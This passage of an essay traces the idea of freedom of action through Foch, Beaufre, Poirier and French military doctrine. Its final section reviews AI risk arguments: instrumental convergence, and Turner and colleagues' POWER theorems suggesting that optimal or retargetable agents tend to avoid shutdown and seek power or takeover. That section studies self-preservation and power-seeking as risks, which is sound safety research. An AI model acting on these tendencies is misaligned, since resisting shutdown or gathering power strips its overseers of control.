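Beaufre does not write this equation, but it shows why the division is hard. If $p$ is too small, the enemy disrupts the plan before it is under way. If $m$ is too small, the force never reaches the decisive point, and if $d$ is too small, it arrives but can do nothing. In Foch's account of Italy in 1796, the posts at Voltri and Montenegino were the protection, the move towards Carcare was the preparation, and the mass that attacked d'Argenteau was the decisive action. The categories can overlap, since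 Rampon's men held the earthworks one day and joined the attack the next.

Foch had distinguished only the main body from everything else. Beaufre improves on this by separating the troops who stop the enemy's plan from those who advance one's own, since a commander can easily handle one well and the other badly. His distinction also applies to means other than troops. A government may use its diplomats to keep a neighbour neutral, which protects its own side, or to isolate the enemy, which prepares for an attack.

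Beaufre then sums up strategy as reaching the decisive point by means of freedom of action, which the strategist gains through a correct economy of force, that is, by dividing his means well. This makes freedom an intermediate step, which fits badly with the claim that the whole struggle comes down to freedom of action. A side could win a great deal of freedom and waste it, and an opponent could give up before either side had won much.

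The advice also appears circular. Concentrating at the decisive point requires freedom of action, freedom of action requires the right economy of force, and judging the right economy of force requires knowing how much the decisive action will need. A planner can escape this circle by choosing the decisive point first and working backwards from it, but only if he already knows what he wants. This is another sign that Beaufre's freedom of action depends on an aim.

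### The five patterns

In the *Introduction*, Beaufre tries to be more practical than Foch by setting out five patterns of strategy. The pattern that suits a side depends on how much is at stake, how strong its means are and how much freedom it has to use them.

| Aim | Means | Freedom of action | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | Very strong | Not a separate condition | Direct threat |
| Modest | Too weak for a decisive threat | Narrow where force is concerned | Indirect pressure, by political, diplomatic or economic action |
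| Major | Limited | Narrow | A series of small actions that combine threats, pressure and limited force |
| Major | Too weak for a military victory | Wide | A long struggle of low intensity that wears the opponent out |
| Not a separate condition | Strong enough for a military victory | Not a separate condition | A violent war, as short as possible |

The third pattern describes Hitler's moves before 1939, and the fourth describes Mao Zedong's wars. Napoleon is the obvious model for the last. Foch wrote almost entirely about this pattern, so the table shows how much of conflict he left out.

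The patterns are better read as common cases than as a complete classification that a planner could use to look up a strategy. Three conditions with two values each would give eight combinations, but the table has only five rows, some of which omit a condition. A state with a major aim, strong means and little freedom to use them has no row of its own, although the United States was in roughly that position in Vietnam when Beaufre wrote about it.

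In the table, Beaufre distinguishes freedom of action from strength. A guerrilla band with very few means can have wide freedom to use them because nobody it cares about will object, while a great power with enormous means can have very little freedom. This distinction is useful, but it also changes what the term refers to. In the derivation, the two sides fight over freedom of action, and each limits the other's. In the five patterns, freedom of action is a condition that a side finds itself in before it chooses a strategy, and allies, neutrals, voters or the danger of a wider war may limit it more than the opponent does. The two uses are compatible, since the freedom a side wins in one round may be its starting point in the next, but a theory of two wills has no obvious place for neutrals and voters.

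### Strategic fencing

In the chapter on classical military strategy in the 1965 printing of *Introduction à la stratégie*, Beaufre lists about twenty moves in what he calls strategic fencing. Some have names from fencing, such as the feint, the parry, the riposte and the disengagement. Others, such as concentrating and dispersing, are ways of arranging one's forces. Beaufre holds that a side makes each of these moves to gain freedom of action, regain it or take it away from the opponent.

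Some of the moves affect freedom of action in obvious ways. A threat limits the opponent's freedom by forcing him to keep troops where they can meet it. A parry stops an attack, and the riposte that follows regains the initiative. A disengagement restores the freedom of a force that the enemy was about to pin down.

Other moves are harder to classify. A successful feint draws away the enemy's reserves and also opens the way for an attack. An attack is the most obvious way to seize the initiative, but it can also use up the attacker's freedom, since troops he has sent forward are hard to call back. The effect of a move therefore depends on the situation and on how the opponent reacts. The list is still helpful as a checklist, because it prompts an officer who wants to attack to consider what he will be able to do afterwards.

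### Total strategy

In Foch's theory, a general wins the war and the government then takes the political gains. Beaufre thought this division of labor had ended. Nuclear weapons had made a decisive battle between great powers suicidal, and he concluded from the failure at Suez that a government has to prepare politically and diplomatically before its soldiers move. "Major war and true peace will have died together," he wrote, and he called what remained Peace-War, a permanent conflict below the level of all-out fighting.

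Beaufre calls the combined direction of military, political, economic and diplomatic action "total strategy". The head of government is in charge of it, and the generals run the military part, which may be the largest or may only support the others, depending on the case. Total strategy also includes drawing third parties away from the adversary, because this reduces the adversary's freedom of action.

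Beaufre's definition of strategy changed as its subject grew. Abegglen traces how it moved in his later books from the dialectic of wills to the choice of means likely to achieve the ends of policy. By *Strategy of Action*, the book that followed the 1966 essay, Beaufre was applying his method to allies and neutrals as well as enemies, and to cooperation as well as conflict. The new definition is a sensible description of what governments do, but his argument that strategy is a struggle for freedom of action depends on an opponent who is trying to do to you what you are trying to do to him, and the definition no longer includes one. Freedom of action survives in the later method, but as one item in an assessment rather than the object of the whole struggle. A planner compares it with each side's means, interests and constraints, and with the value each side attaches to its aims.

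### Indirect strategy and the narrow margin

Beaufre divided total strategy into direct strategy, in which force is the main instrument, and indirect strategy, in which force is secondary to psychology and planning. He compared them to the major and minor keys in music. He took the word "indirect" from his friend Liddell Hart, who mostly used it to mean approaching an enemy army from an unexpected direction. Beaufre used it to mean seeking a decision outside the fighting.

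A side turns to indirect strategy when the danger of escalation or its own weakness leaves it only a narrow margin of freedom. Beaufre calls indirect strategy the art of making the best use of that margin. He adds that the narrower the margin, the more important exploiting it becomes, because nothing else can change a situation that nuclear weapons have frozen. This argument gives a government content with the status quo no reason to exploit the margin itself, though such a government has good reason to watch how its opponent uses it.

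One form of indirect strategy, which Beaufre called the artichoke manoeuvre, is to take territory in bites too small and too quick for anyone to start a major war over them. The other is to wear the opponent out. In this second form, the local fighting, or "interior manoeuvre", only has to continue. The main effort goes into the "exterior manoeuvre", which uses diplomacy, propaganda and opinion abroad to tie down the stronger side, as the Lilliputians tied down Gulliver. In Beaufre's play on words, the aim is to *convaincre* (convince) an enemy whom one cannot *vaincre* (defeat).

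Beaufre explains the interior side with six rules that guerrillas follow. They accept combat only with overwhelming superiority, and attack only when they are sure of destroying the target. They keep the population silent or friendly through terror, propaganda and small successes. They attack whatever the stronger side leaves unguarded, to make it spread out. They value the psychological effect of an action more than its material effect, and they live off the population and take their weapons from the enemy. A regular army scattered to guard everything can do little else, and the guerrillas gain freedom of action as the army loses some of its own. At best, they grow into battalions and then divisions and drive the enemy out, as the Chinese communists did to the Nationalists.

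In Algeria the guerrillas never got that far. The French army had reduced them to a precarious defence, and by Beaufre's account they then aimed only to last. Their political movement, the FLN, took its case to the world. The French had the means to strike its bases along the Tunisian and Moroccan borders, but their bombing of the Tunisian village of Sakiet caused a widespread outcry, and Beaufre says outside pressure of this kind held them back. Foreign sympathy also gave the guerrillas and the population hope of holding out, and after seven years France gave in.

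Algeria is good evidence that the decision is psychological, because the side with the stronger army stopped fighting. It fits less well with the claim that the struggle is about freedom of action, because at the end the French had far more military freedom than the guerrillas. Beaufre deals with this by counting political limits as lost freedom. That is right for the border bases, which the French wanted to attack and could not. But he also says that the rebels had staked everything, while the French were defending relatively marginal interests. If France left because Algeria was no longer worth fighting for, it changed its mind without losing the freedom to continue. Beaufre could reply that a loss of will is also a loss of freedom, but his theory would then be open to the same charge of circularity as Foch's.

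Vietnam interested Beaufre because both sides seemed to be learning the same kind of strategy. The Americans first tried to secure the countryside with a programme that copied British methods in Malaya. It half failed, and they then bombed North Vietnam and threatened to extend the bombing to its industry. Beaufre argues that this did not work because the bombing stiffened North Vietnamese resistance and because the threat was so carefully controlled that it showed how inhibited the Americans were. A side that reveals how little freedom it has weakens its threats. As with Garibaldi at Dijon, the outcome depended partly on what one side believed about freedom of action.

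By the time Beaufre wrote the essay, the Americans had sent large land forces, and he thought a complete military victory increasingly doubtful. He expected both sides to try to wear each other down, and then to negotiate while still fighting, with military successes most valuable just as negotiations opened. He forecast the years up to the Paris agreement of 1973 well but the end of the war poorly, since North Vietnam's regular army won it by conquering the South in 1975. Beaufre had described that kind of ending as the guerrillas' best outcome, but thought they could not reach it in most cases.

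According to Shurkin, Beaufre thought that announcing a deadline was one of the worst mistakes the stronger side could make in such a war, and he opposed negotiating with guerrillas because an offer to talk shows them that their enemy is tired. His 1966 essay is less absolute. In it, the stronger side cannot impose a solution, so it has to bring its opponent to accept a compromise, and it starts by making a declaration of peace aimed at world opinion. Perhaps Beaufre was only describing what governments in this position end up doing, and still thought them unwise to do it so early.

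### A formula for strategy

Beaufre reduced all this to a formula, which Abegglen takes from the *Introduction*:

$$S = K F \psi t$$

$S$ stands for strategy, which only makes sense as a product if it means something like the total effect a side can produce. $F$ is material force, $\psi$ is the psychological factor, $t$ is time and $K$ is a factor specific to the case. Abegglen compares the formula with Clausewitz's remark that an enemy's power of resistance is the product of his total means and the strength of his will. Beaufre adds time and the specific factor to these two.

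Because the factors multiply, a side that is weak in one can make up for it in the others. Suppose a guerrilla movement has a tenth of its opponent's force and the same $K$. To produce the same effect, it needs a product of $\psi$ and $t$ ten times as large, for example twice the psychological strength for five times as long. If any factor falls to zero, so does the result. This is sound, since an army without will, or will without any means, achieves nothing. Direct strategy relies on a large $F$, and indirect strategy on $\psi$ and $t$.

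The trouble is that both sides are in the same war for the same length of time. If we compare them by dividing one side's $S$ by the other's, $t$ cancels:

$$\frac{S_1}{S_2} = \frac{K_1 F_1 \psi_1}{K_2 F_2 \psi_2}$$

By this formula, a longer war should favour neither side. Yet Beaufre's account of Algeria centres on how a longer war favoured the rebels, because time wore down French will faster than theirs. So $\psi$ ought to depend on $t$, and differently for each side. One could include this effect in $K$, but then $K$ would determine most of the result, and nobody could say its value in advance.

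The formula also leaves out two things that were central to the theory. Each $S$ describes only one side, although the theory treats strategy as a dialectic. The formula also has no symbol for freedom of action, which is either part of $K$ or missing altogether. Like Foch's formula for security, it is best taken as a reminder of what to consider.

### The critics

Bernard Brodie reviewed Beaufre's first two books on strategy in *General André Beaufre on strategy* (1965), an eight-page paper in the British journal *Survival*. Brodie was a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND and one of the architects of American nuclear strategy. He called himself a pragmatist and complained that Beaufre insisted on riding an "intellectual high horse". The two men argued further in the journal's December issue.

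Shurkin, who reports the complaint, replies that Brodie knew the French language but did not understand the French. Beaufre's method of questioning every premise and then building a system step by step belongs to a national tradition, and Shurkin finds it lucid. This explains why an American reader was irritated, but he may still have been right, because a method can belong to a national tradition and produce nothing useful. A better reply is that a general theory let Beaufre treat a nuclear crisis and a guerrilla war as versions of the same contest, when the experts on each had little to say to one another. The five patterns also give a planner questions he can try to answer about the stakes, his means and his freedom to use them.

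Even so, Brodie had a point, because Beaufre never explains how to tell how wide a side's margin of freedom is except by looking at what that side turns out to be able to do. His principle of freedom of action is therefore open to the objection Beaufre himself made to Foch's principles, that they were too abstract to use.

*French Strategy Emergent* criticizes Beaufre on different grounds. It applies his definition of strategy to his own books and finds a dialectic in them between the strategist and the leading Gaullist (a supporter of President de Gaulle's policy of national independence) who directed the French institute of strategic studies. The article still ranks Beaufre as more precise than the better-known General Pierre Gallois, and credits him with showing foreigners how attractive the new French nationalism was. But it implies that Beaufre, while presenting a general theory of strategy,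 was also making a case for France.

The label fits him only in part. Shurkin describes Beaufre as a staunch advocate of the Atlantic alliance, who argued that French nuclear weapons served American interests as well as French ones. Freedom of action was a convenient idea for a country that wanted to depend less on its allies, which may help explain why French readers liked it. But most of the article's references are to Beaufre's writing on deterrence and NATO, where a national motive could easily bias his argument. His derivation of freedom of action from two opposing wills does not mention France, and its gaps would be the same whatever the author's nationality.

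## Poirier and French doctrine: freedom to decide

Foch treated freedom of action as something officers needed to carry out an order, and Beaufre treated it as something two opponents fought over. Lucien Poirier described it as "la liberté de choisir, donc de décider", the freedom to choose and therefore to decide. This description, which mentions neither an order nor an opponent, fits someone who has several options and the authority to choose one. In the nuclear age, that person is more likely to be a president than a general.

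General Martial de Braquilanges quotes the phrase in *De la pérennité des principes de guerre*, published by Theatrum Belli. His footnote cites Poirier's article on the Gulf War's place in the history of strategy, from *La guerre du Golfe*, a 1991 special issue of the journal Stratégique. French troops had just fought in a coalition led by the United States, which gave a French general such as Poirier a good occasion to think about who makes the decisions. But Braquilanges quotes the phrase without the argument around it, so Poirier's other writings are a better guide to why decisions mattered so much to him.

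### From the battlefield to the head of state

Poirier left the military academy of Saint-Cyr in 1938, was captured early in the Second World War, and later served in Indochina and Algeria. In 1965 he joined the Centre de prospective et d'évaluation, a research centre in the armed forces ministry that had to work out what forces France might need in 1985. His task there was to design a nuclear strategy for a medium-sized country.

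In *Le stratège et l'espace*, Poirier (1984) calls strategy politics in action. Armed forces do physical work on the enemy's forces and territory to affect the minds of the enemy's political leaders, who should then take decisions that suit one's own political aims. Beaufre also thought that the end of a conflict was psychological, but Poirier is more definite about whose mind has to change.

The essay suggests why Poirier would tie freedom of action to decisions, though it does not define the term. If each side uses force to impose a decision on the other's government, then the real target is that government's ability to decide for itself. A government can keep this ability even when its general has lost his freedom to move. It may still be able to negotiate, find another ally or fight somewhere else.

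Poirier's "therefore" is too quick, however, because having options is separate from having the authority to choose between them. French politics showed this in 1986, when it was unclear who could choose to use the country's weapons. President François Mitterrand had to govern with a prime minister from the opposing camp, Jacques Chirac, and the two men fought over defence policy. Pincé (2023), in *Trente ans après*, recounts that nobody knew beforehand who would prevail. The political scientist Samy Cohen even questioned the president's nuclear powers, because the 1964 decree that let him order a strike mentioned only the strategic air forces.

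### A risk that nobody can share

Poirier explained his case for independent French nuclear weapons in an interview for IRSEM's *La pensée stratégique, une vocation pour l'École militaire* (2009). He divided the world into three circles. In the innermost, France protects its own territory by nuclear deterrence. In the second, it helps its allies defend Europe, and in the third, the rest of the world, it sends forces abroad to protect its interests. He thought France had to decide alone in the innermost circle because a government that uses nuclear weapons against a nuclear power invites the destruction of its own cities, and no government can be counted on to accept this for another country. He concluded that allies cannot share the nuclear risk and that there can be no real alliance in nuclear strategy. France therefore needed its own weapons and could justify them only by the "selfish"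 protection of its own territory.

Poirier considered this one of the reasons President Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military organisation in 1966 while staying in the Atlantic alliance. Admiral Pierre Lacoste, who worked with Poirier from 1968 to 1971, gives a historical argument for the same view in the IRSEM volume. The Munich agreement of 1938, in which France was one of the protectors that failed Czechoslovakia, had shown that nobody can be sure of an outside protector.

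The argument shows that American protection was uncertain, not that it was worthless. Even a one-in-five chance of American retaliation may still deter an attacker. France continued to benefit from this uncertain protection after 1966, because the American army was still in Germany, between France and the Soviet forces. And if nobody can share a nuclear risk, France's neighbours have no more reason to trust a French guarantee than France had to trust an American one. Poirier accepted this consequence and still held to it in 2009. In the proceedings of a November 2025 colloquium, published by the French atomic energy commission (CEA, 2026), the historian Jenny Raflik-Grenouilleau stresses the early importance of the idea that neither the risk nor the decision to use the weapons could be shared, though France could still discuss strategy with its European partners.

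Independence let the president decide for himself but left him few options. Le Rubicon's *Défense européenne vers la fin d'une dissuasion française chimiquement pure* (2024) explains that France could not afford an arsenal as complete as the American one and at first had only its Mirage IV bombers. On its own, it could only threaten Soviet cities. In 1967 NATO adopted flexible response, a doctrine of answering an attack at whatever level it chose, but France lacked the means to do the same. A president facing a Soviet invasion might have had to choose between giving in and starting a nuclear exchange that would destroy his country.

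Poirier tried to widen this choice with what he called the test, in which a large conventional force would meet the invader to find out what he intended. Theatrum Belli's *Le nucléaire dans l'armée de Terre* puts this force at 220,000 men, 1,500 tanks, 400 artillery pieces and 450 combat aircraft. It had to be big enough that only a serious attack could push it aside, and it had to hold out long enough for the president to judge whether France's vital interests were in danger, but it did not have to win. If he thought they were in danger, he could order an "ultimate warning", a single massive nuclear strike on the invading forces. The invader would then have to stop or expect the next strike to fall on his cities.

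The warning gave the president a further option and some time to consider it, which is freedom to choose in a practical form. Beaufre had wanted something similar for the French governments of the 1930s. It is much less clear whether the warning would have worked, because it relied on the Soviets reading a massive nuclear strike as a message and answering with restraint. Lacoste never found the concept convincing and thought people used it to justify tactical weapons the artillery already wanted.

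### Independent judgement and the information it needs

The president was supposed to decide on the basis of France's vital interests alone, whatever the state of the battle. Mitterrand made this separation between the decision and the battle explicit by renaming the tactical weapons "pre-strategic". He also supported a new rapid action force, officially meant to stop Soviet armoured formations. According to *Le nucléaire dans l'armée de Terre*, its less advertised purpose was to make contact with the enemy early and far forward, so that the president could judge the situation before the main army had assembled. All five divisions practised this in southern Germany in September 1987.

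Braquilanges makes the same demand of the army today. He wants France to keep its autonomy in assessing a situation, and he considers this as important as its ability to act alone in an emergency. An ally that supplies all the pictures and intercepted messages can influence the decision without giving any orders. Poirier had already warned in 1984 that an enemy who destroyed a country's satellites could blind its political and military leaders and open the way for a surprise nuclear attack.

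Yet independence meant to protect a government's judgement can also leave it with less information on which to base that judgement. Pincé describes studies by Chirac's advisers, made between 1986 and 1988, of the disadvantages for France of staying outside NATO's integrated command. They found that France had to accept decisions it had not helped to make and was short of information, even though it cooperated with the alliance in some areas, such as detecting aircraft.

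### How four principles became three

French officers now learn three principles of war: freedom of action, economy of force (or of means) and concentration of efforts. Their teachers often credit all three to Foch. Foch's own list named four principles, followed by "etc.", and did not name concentration of efforts. Dupas argues that the modern version is a distorted reading of Foch. The table follows his account of what happened to each part of Foch's list.

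| On Foch's list | In the modern three |
|---|---|
| Economy of force | Became both economy of force and concentration of efforts |
| Freedom of action | Kept its name but lost its link with the subordinate's initiative |
| Free disposal of forces | Supplies the modern meaning of freedom of action |
| Security | Its tactical half merged into freedom of action, while material security has no heading |
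| "etc." | Disappeared |

The change took decades. Braquilanges dates the three principles to the end of the nineteenth century. That is about right for the ideas, but the present list is much closer to the 1973 regulations than to anything Maillard or Foch wrote.

Dupas complains that "economy of means" sounds like a rule about equipment, whereas Foch understood economy of force as getting all possible use out of one's resources, including morale. He also points out that Foch expected victory from a combination of efforts, which commanders should concentrate only in some cases. He adds that material security might deserve its own principle, since French troops on recent missions have often had to stay in one place. Above all, he dislikes officers reciting three fixed rules to justify themselves, when Foch had wanted to make their minds more flexible.

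Dupas is clearly right that the army should not credit this list to Foch, but it is harder to say how much damage the change has done. Foch himself treated security as the practical form of freedom of action, so merging the two distorts his thinking only slightly, and a list of three is easier to remember under fire. Some officers also keep more of Foch's meaning in the short list than Dupas allows. Under economy of force, for example, Braquilanges quotes Foch on getting full use out of one's forces and includes morale, training and experience. The loss of the subordinate's initiative is more serious, because an officer who learns that freedom of action means keeping out of the enemy's grip may never learn that Foch's chapter was about how to obey.

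The "etc." that ended Foch's list of principles has certainly gone. Braquilanges considers newer candidates, including surprise, uncertainty and sudden overwhelming action, and concludes that they are only conditions for applying the three principles. Rodier, in his staff-college dissertation *Des principes de la guerre aujourd'hui, pourquoi faire ?*, is less strict about the number and concedes that nobody agrees on it, or even on whether such principles exist. He still puts freedom of action first, and quotes General Éric de La Maisonneuve's claim that the struggle for it is the essence of strategy, which is Beaufre's conclusion without the reasoning Beaufre used to reach it.

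### Freedom of action in official language

After quoting Poirier, Braquilanges defines freedom of action more fully as freedom from three kinds of constraint: those the enemy tries to impose, those of the natural surroundings, and an army's own limits, such as those of supply, morale and available equipment. A force free of these constraints can control its own actions and make the enemy react to its timing. This definition improves on Foch's because it covers shortages as well as the enemy. It also makes the principle very broad, since almost anything that helps an army increases its freedom of action.

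President Emmanuel Macron applied the term to the state in the 2017 strategic review, writing that France needed a complete and balanced set of armed forces to ensure "its national independence, its strategic autonomy and its freedom of action". Strategic autonomy usually means a state's ability to assess a situation, decide and act without needing another state's permission or help, which is very close to Poirier's freedom to decide. Macron lists strategic autonomy and freedom of action separately but does not explain how they differ. The government issued newer reviews in 2022 and 2025, so his sentence is evidence only of how French leaders used the terms in 2017.

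Others have extended the term "freedom of action" even further. In nuclear policy, Rodier applies it to keeping up with weapons technology, and he criticises France for ending its nuclear tests. In business, he equates it with a company's ability to finance itself. In these examples, the term means not depending on others and no longer involves an enemy.

### When one freedom costs another

In each of its French uses, "freedom of action" means that an agent can do what it has decided without someone else preventing it. But the agent may be a captain, an army or a president, and giving more freedom to one can mean taking it from another.

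Poirier describes such a case in his history of command. Until the First World War, governments could not communicate with distant colonies quickly enough to control events there. Officers on the spot made policy by force of arms, and the government at home usually approved it afterwards. Their great initiative reduced the state's freedom to decide. By 1984, satellites allowed a government to follow and direct operations on the other side of the world almost immediately. Poirier welcomed this because he believed that soldiers should serve political aims. However, Foch's active obedience requires a superior to leave the choice of means to the man on the ground, which may be difficult for a minister who can watch operations closely as they happen.

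Nuclear weapons sharpened this conflict. In 1956, according to *Le nucléaire dans l'armée de Terre*, President Eisenhower allowed NATO's supreme commander in Europe to use tactical nuclear missiles on his own authority. Kennedy later took that authority back. Any freedom the general had to use the missiles was freedom the president had given up. The French First Army had a related problem, because it had to test the enemy's intentions for the president and also serve as NATO's only reserve in central Europe. One of its commanders, General Jacques Antoine de Barry, joked that the job required a touch of schizophrenia. A commander thinking only of the battle might have kept his divisions back for a counterattack, while the president might have wanted them in contact with the enemy as soon as possible.

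An alliance creates the same tension between states. Before 1966, each French division in Germany had the use of eight launchers for Honest John, an American nuclear missile with a range of about fifty kilometres. The warheads stayed in American depots, so French gunners could fire them only if Washington agreed. By the end of June 1966 the Americans had taken the warheads away. The French army did not set up its first regiment with Pluton, the French replacement, until 1975, so for nine years it had fewer nuclear options than before. France mainly gained the freedom to stay out, because its troops in Germany were no longer under NATO's operational command and Paris could decide whether and when they would join a battle.

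Whether this was a good exchange depends on which danger a government fears more. A government afraid that its allies will drag it into a war has good reason to give up some means for a freer decision, while one that expects to be attacked and to need help may do better to give up some freedom for more means. The French principles do not settle the question, and they can even conflict. Braquilanges recommends using allied units to spare French ones, which is economy of force, but to preserve freedom of action he also warns against being naive about coalitions.

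Poirier's own solution was to form alliances as circumstances required, in place of a NATO organisation that he called obsolete. This would leave France free to decide until the last moment. But it is hard to plan with allies who may not turn up, and armies that have not trained together work badly together, which is why Braquilanges wants French staffs to master the common procedures. Independence also risks becoming an aim in itself. In the IRSEM volume, Jean Dufourcq recalls a warning by the French strategist Admiral Raoul Castex that security can become so demanding that it replaces the objective it was meant to protect.

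France returned to NATO's integrated command in 2009. General Pierre-Marie Gallois, who did much to inspire the French nuclear force, was unenthusiastic because he feared that France would become less useful as a mediator if it openly joined one camp. Pincé notes that France kept its autonomy of decision after returning. If so, the choice between means and decisions was less stark than it seemed during the quarrel of 1966, since a government can share headquarters and planning with allies and still keep its most important decisions to itself.

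## AI risk arguments: power as the ability to reach many goals

Foch's officer had an order, Beaufre's opponents each had an aim, and Poirier's president had vital interests to protect. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence try to predict how a very capable machine would behave when nobody knows its goal. They argue that it would probably try to keep and extend its ability to act, because this ability helps with nearly every goal. They call this idea instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals would converge on the same means.

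### From drives to power

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave an early version of the argument. He expected advanced AI systems of any design to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources, because doing so would help them achieve their goals. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to keep itself running, because it cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to improve its chances of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics.

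The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2012 and developed it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that some things raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists his five examples: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Later writers added optionality, which means reaching positions that keep more goals achievable. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), points out that the concept of power itself played little part in the early papers. Power became the general heading later, because survival, information and resources all help an agent do more.

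A common objection is that humans seek power because evolution selected for it, and that machines will not share this history. Joseph Carlsmith replies in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that the argument for AI risk rests on the usefulness of power, not on human nature. He takes more seriously a stronger version of the objection, which is that evolution involved no effort to prevent power-seeking, while engineers can make that effort and may find that it isn't very hard to succeed, even if power is useful.

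### How to calculate POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalized the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* so that they could prove things about it. Their agent acts in a simplified world called a Markov decision process. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as where the agent is in a maze. At each step the agent takes an action that leads to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A *reward function* $R$ represents a goal by giving every state a number. If the goal is to reach the maze's exit, the exit gets a high number and all other states get low ones.

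The *discount* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives in two steps counts as 0.81. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an *optimal policy* yields the largest possible total of discounted reward. $V^*(s)$ is that total when the agent starts from state $s$.

$V^*(s)$ measures how well the agent can do at one goal. To measure how well it can do at many, Turner and colleagues average over reward functions, make two corrections and call the result POWER:

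$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the starting state, because the agent is already there and has no control over it. It multiplies by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ because the total reward would otherwise grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

In the simplest case, the agent can move from $s$ to any of $k$ end states in one step and must then stay there for good. Each end state has a reward drawn independently and evenly from the range 0 to 1. The best plan is to go to the end state with the highest reward, $M$, and collect it at every later step:

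$$V^*(s) = R(s) + \gamma M + \gamma^2 M + \ldots = R(s) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}M$$

The two corrections remove everything except $M$, so POWER is the average of $M$. All $k$ rewards fall below a number $x$ with probability $x^k$, which gives

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \int_0^1 (1 - x^k)\,dx = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

| End states within reach | POWER | Gain from the last one added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | |
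| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

Each additional end state an agent can reach helps it less than the one before, and an agent that can already reach ten good ones gains almost nothing from an eleventh.

Now suppose the agent must choose between two doors, one leading to a single end state and the other to three, and is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. Each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is behind the second door for three quarters of reward functions. For the remaining quarter, the first door is the right choice, even though the agent has less POWER behind it (0.5, compared with 0.75 behind the second).

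These figures depend on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues point out that if the average includes only a goal that rewards shutdown, the shutdown state has the most POWER. Spreading the rewards evenly represents ignorance about what the agent wants, and anyone who knows more should use a different average.

### What the theorem shows

The theorem uses a looser sense of "most" goals, so it does not need rewards to be evenly spread. It considers the variants of any reward function that result from swapping rewards between states. Under the theorem's conditions, at least as many variants favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the one that keeps fewer.

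*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once by running into a ghost, or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose a goal gives death 10 points, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. Swapping the scores of death and the cherry gives a goal that favours the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple gives one that favours the apple. Of the six ways to assign the three scores, two make death the best outcome and four make survival best.

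The main condition is a symmetry in the environment. The larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that relabelling states can turn the smaller set into part of the larger. In Pac-Man, for example, death can be relabelled as either fruit. Shutdown often meets the condition because modellers usually represent it as a single state that leads only to itself, while an agent that keeps running can reach many other states and stay in them. Turner and colleagues prove that for most goals, in this sense, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids such a shutdown state.

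The theorem also assumes that the agent acts optimally in a finite world that it can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The count also weights every variant of a goal equally, but designers usually try to specify a good one, so a variant that rewards disaster may be much less likely to arise than one that rewards useful work.

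Even within the model, more POWER is not always worth having. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can move to a position with a POWER of 3/4 or to one with 2/3, but the first move is optimal for only a third of reward functions and is a detour for the rest. This is a good answer to the objection that the theorem is true by definition. The theorem is most useful when choosing either option rules out the other, which may be common when actions are hard to reverse.

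The conclusions about AI risk go well beyond the proof. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, but they do not claim to know when one agent's gain in POWER reduces that of others. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicts that most goals one could write down formally would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He put the chance that unaligned AI wipes out humanity within fifty years at about 70 per cent. The theorem supports one premise of that forecast, and most of the others concern how people will build and train AI.

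### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality and considered any decision-maker that people can retarget, meaning that changing some setting, such as the reward function, changes the outcome it chooses. Suppose every setting that leads to outcome A has $n$ distinct variants that lead to B instead, and no two of these settings share a variant. Then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to B as to A, so B accounts for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the settings that lead to either outcome. With one end state behind the first door and three behind the second, $n$ is 3 and the share is again three quarters.

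The decision-maker can be quite stupid. One example takes a number from one to six and picks death if the number is one and survival otherwise, so five of the six numbers lead to survival. The result does not apply to a decision-maker that always does the same thing, because it is not retargetable.

Their larger example is the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An older learning algorithm called DQN explores so badly that it never leaves the first room, whatever rewards the designers set, so they cannot retarget it to other rooms. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, can find its way through the level, and changing the rewards would probably send it to different places. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable and will therefore produce more power-seeking agents. The claim about retargetability is plausible, since people want AI systems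 that they can direct to many tasks. However, designers could also direct a retargetable system away from harmful outcomes, if they know which settings do this.

In the same game, the predicted behaviour depends on whether the settings determine the score of each move or of each outcome. The player has five possible opening moves: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose it dies unless it goes down. If the settings determine the score of each move, four fifths of them favour something other than down. If they determine the score of each outcome, most favour going down, because survival leads to many more outcomes than death. Turner and Tadepalli discuss this difference and consider retargeting over outcomes both more useful and more worrying. That seems right, but anyone applying the result to a real system has to find out whether its settings determine the scores of moves or of outcomes.

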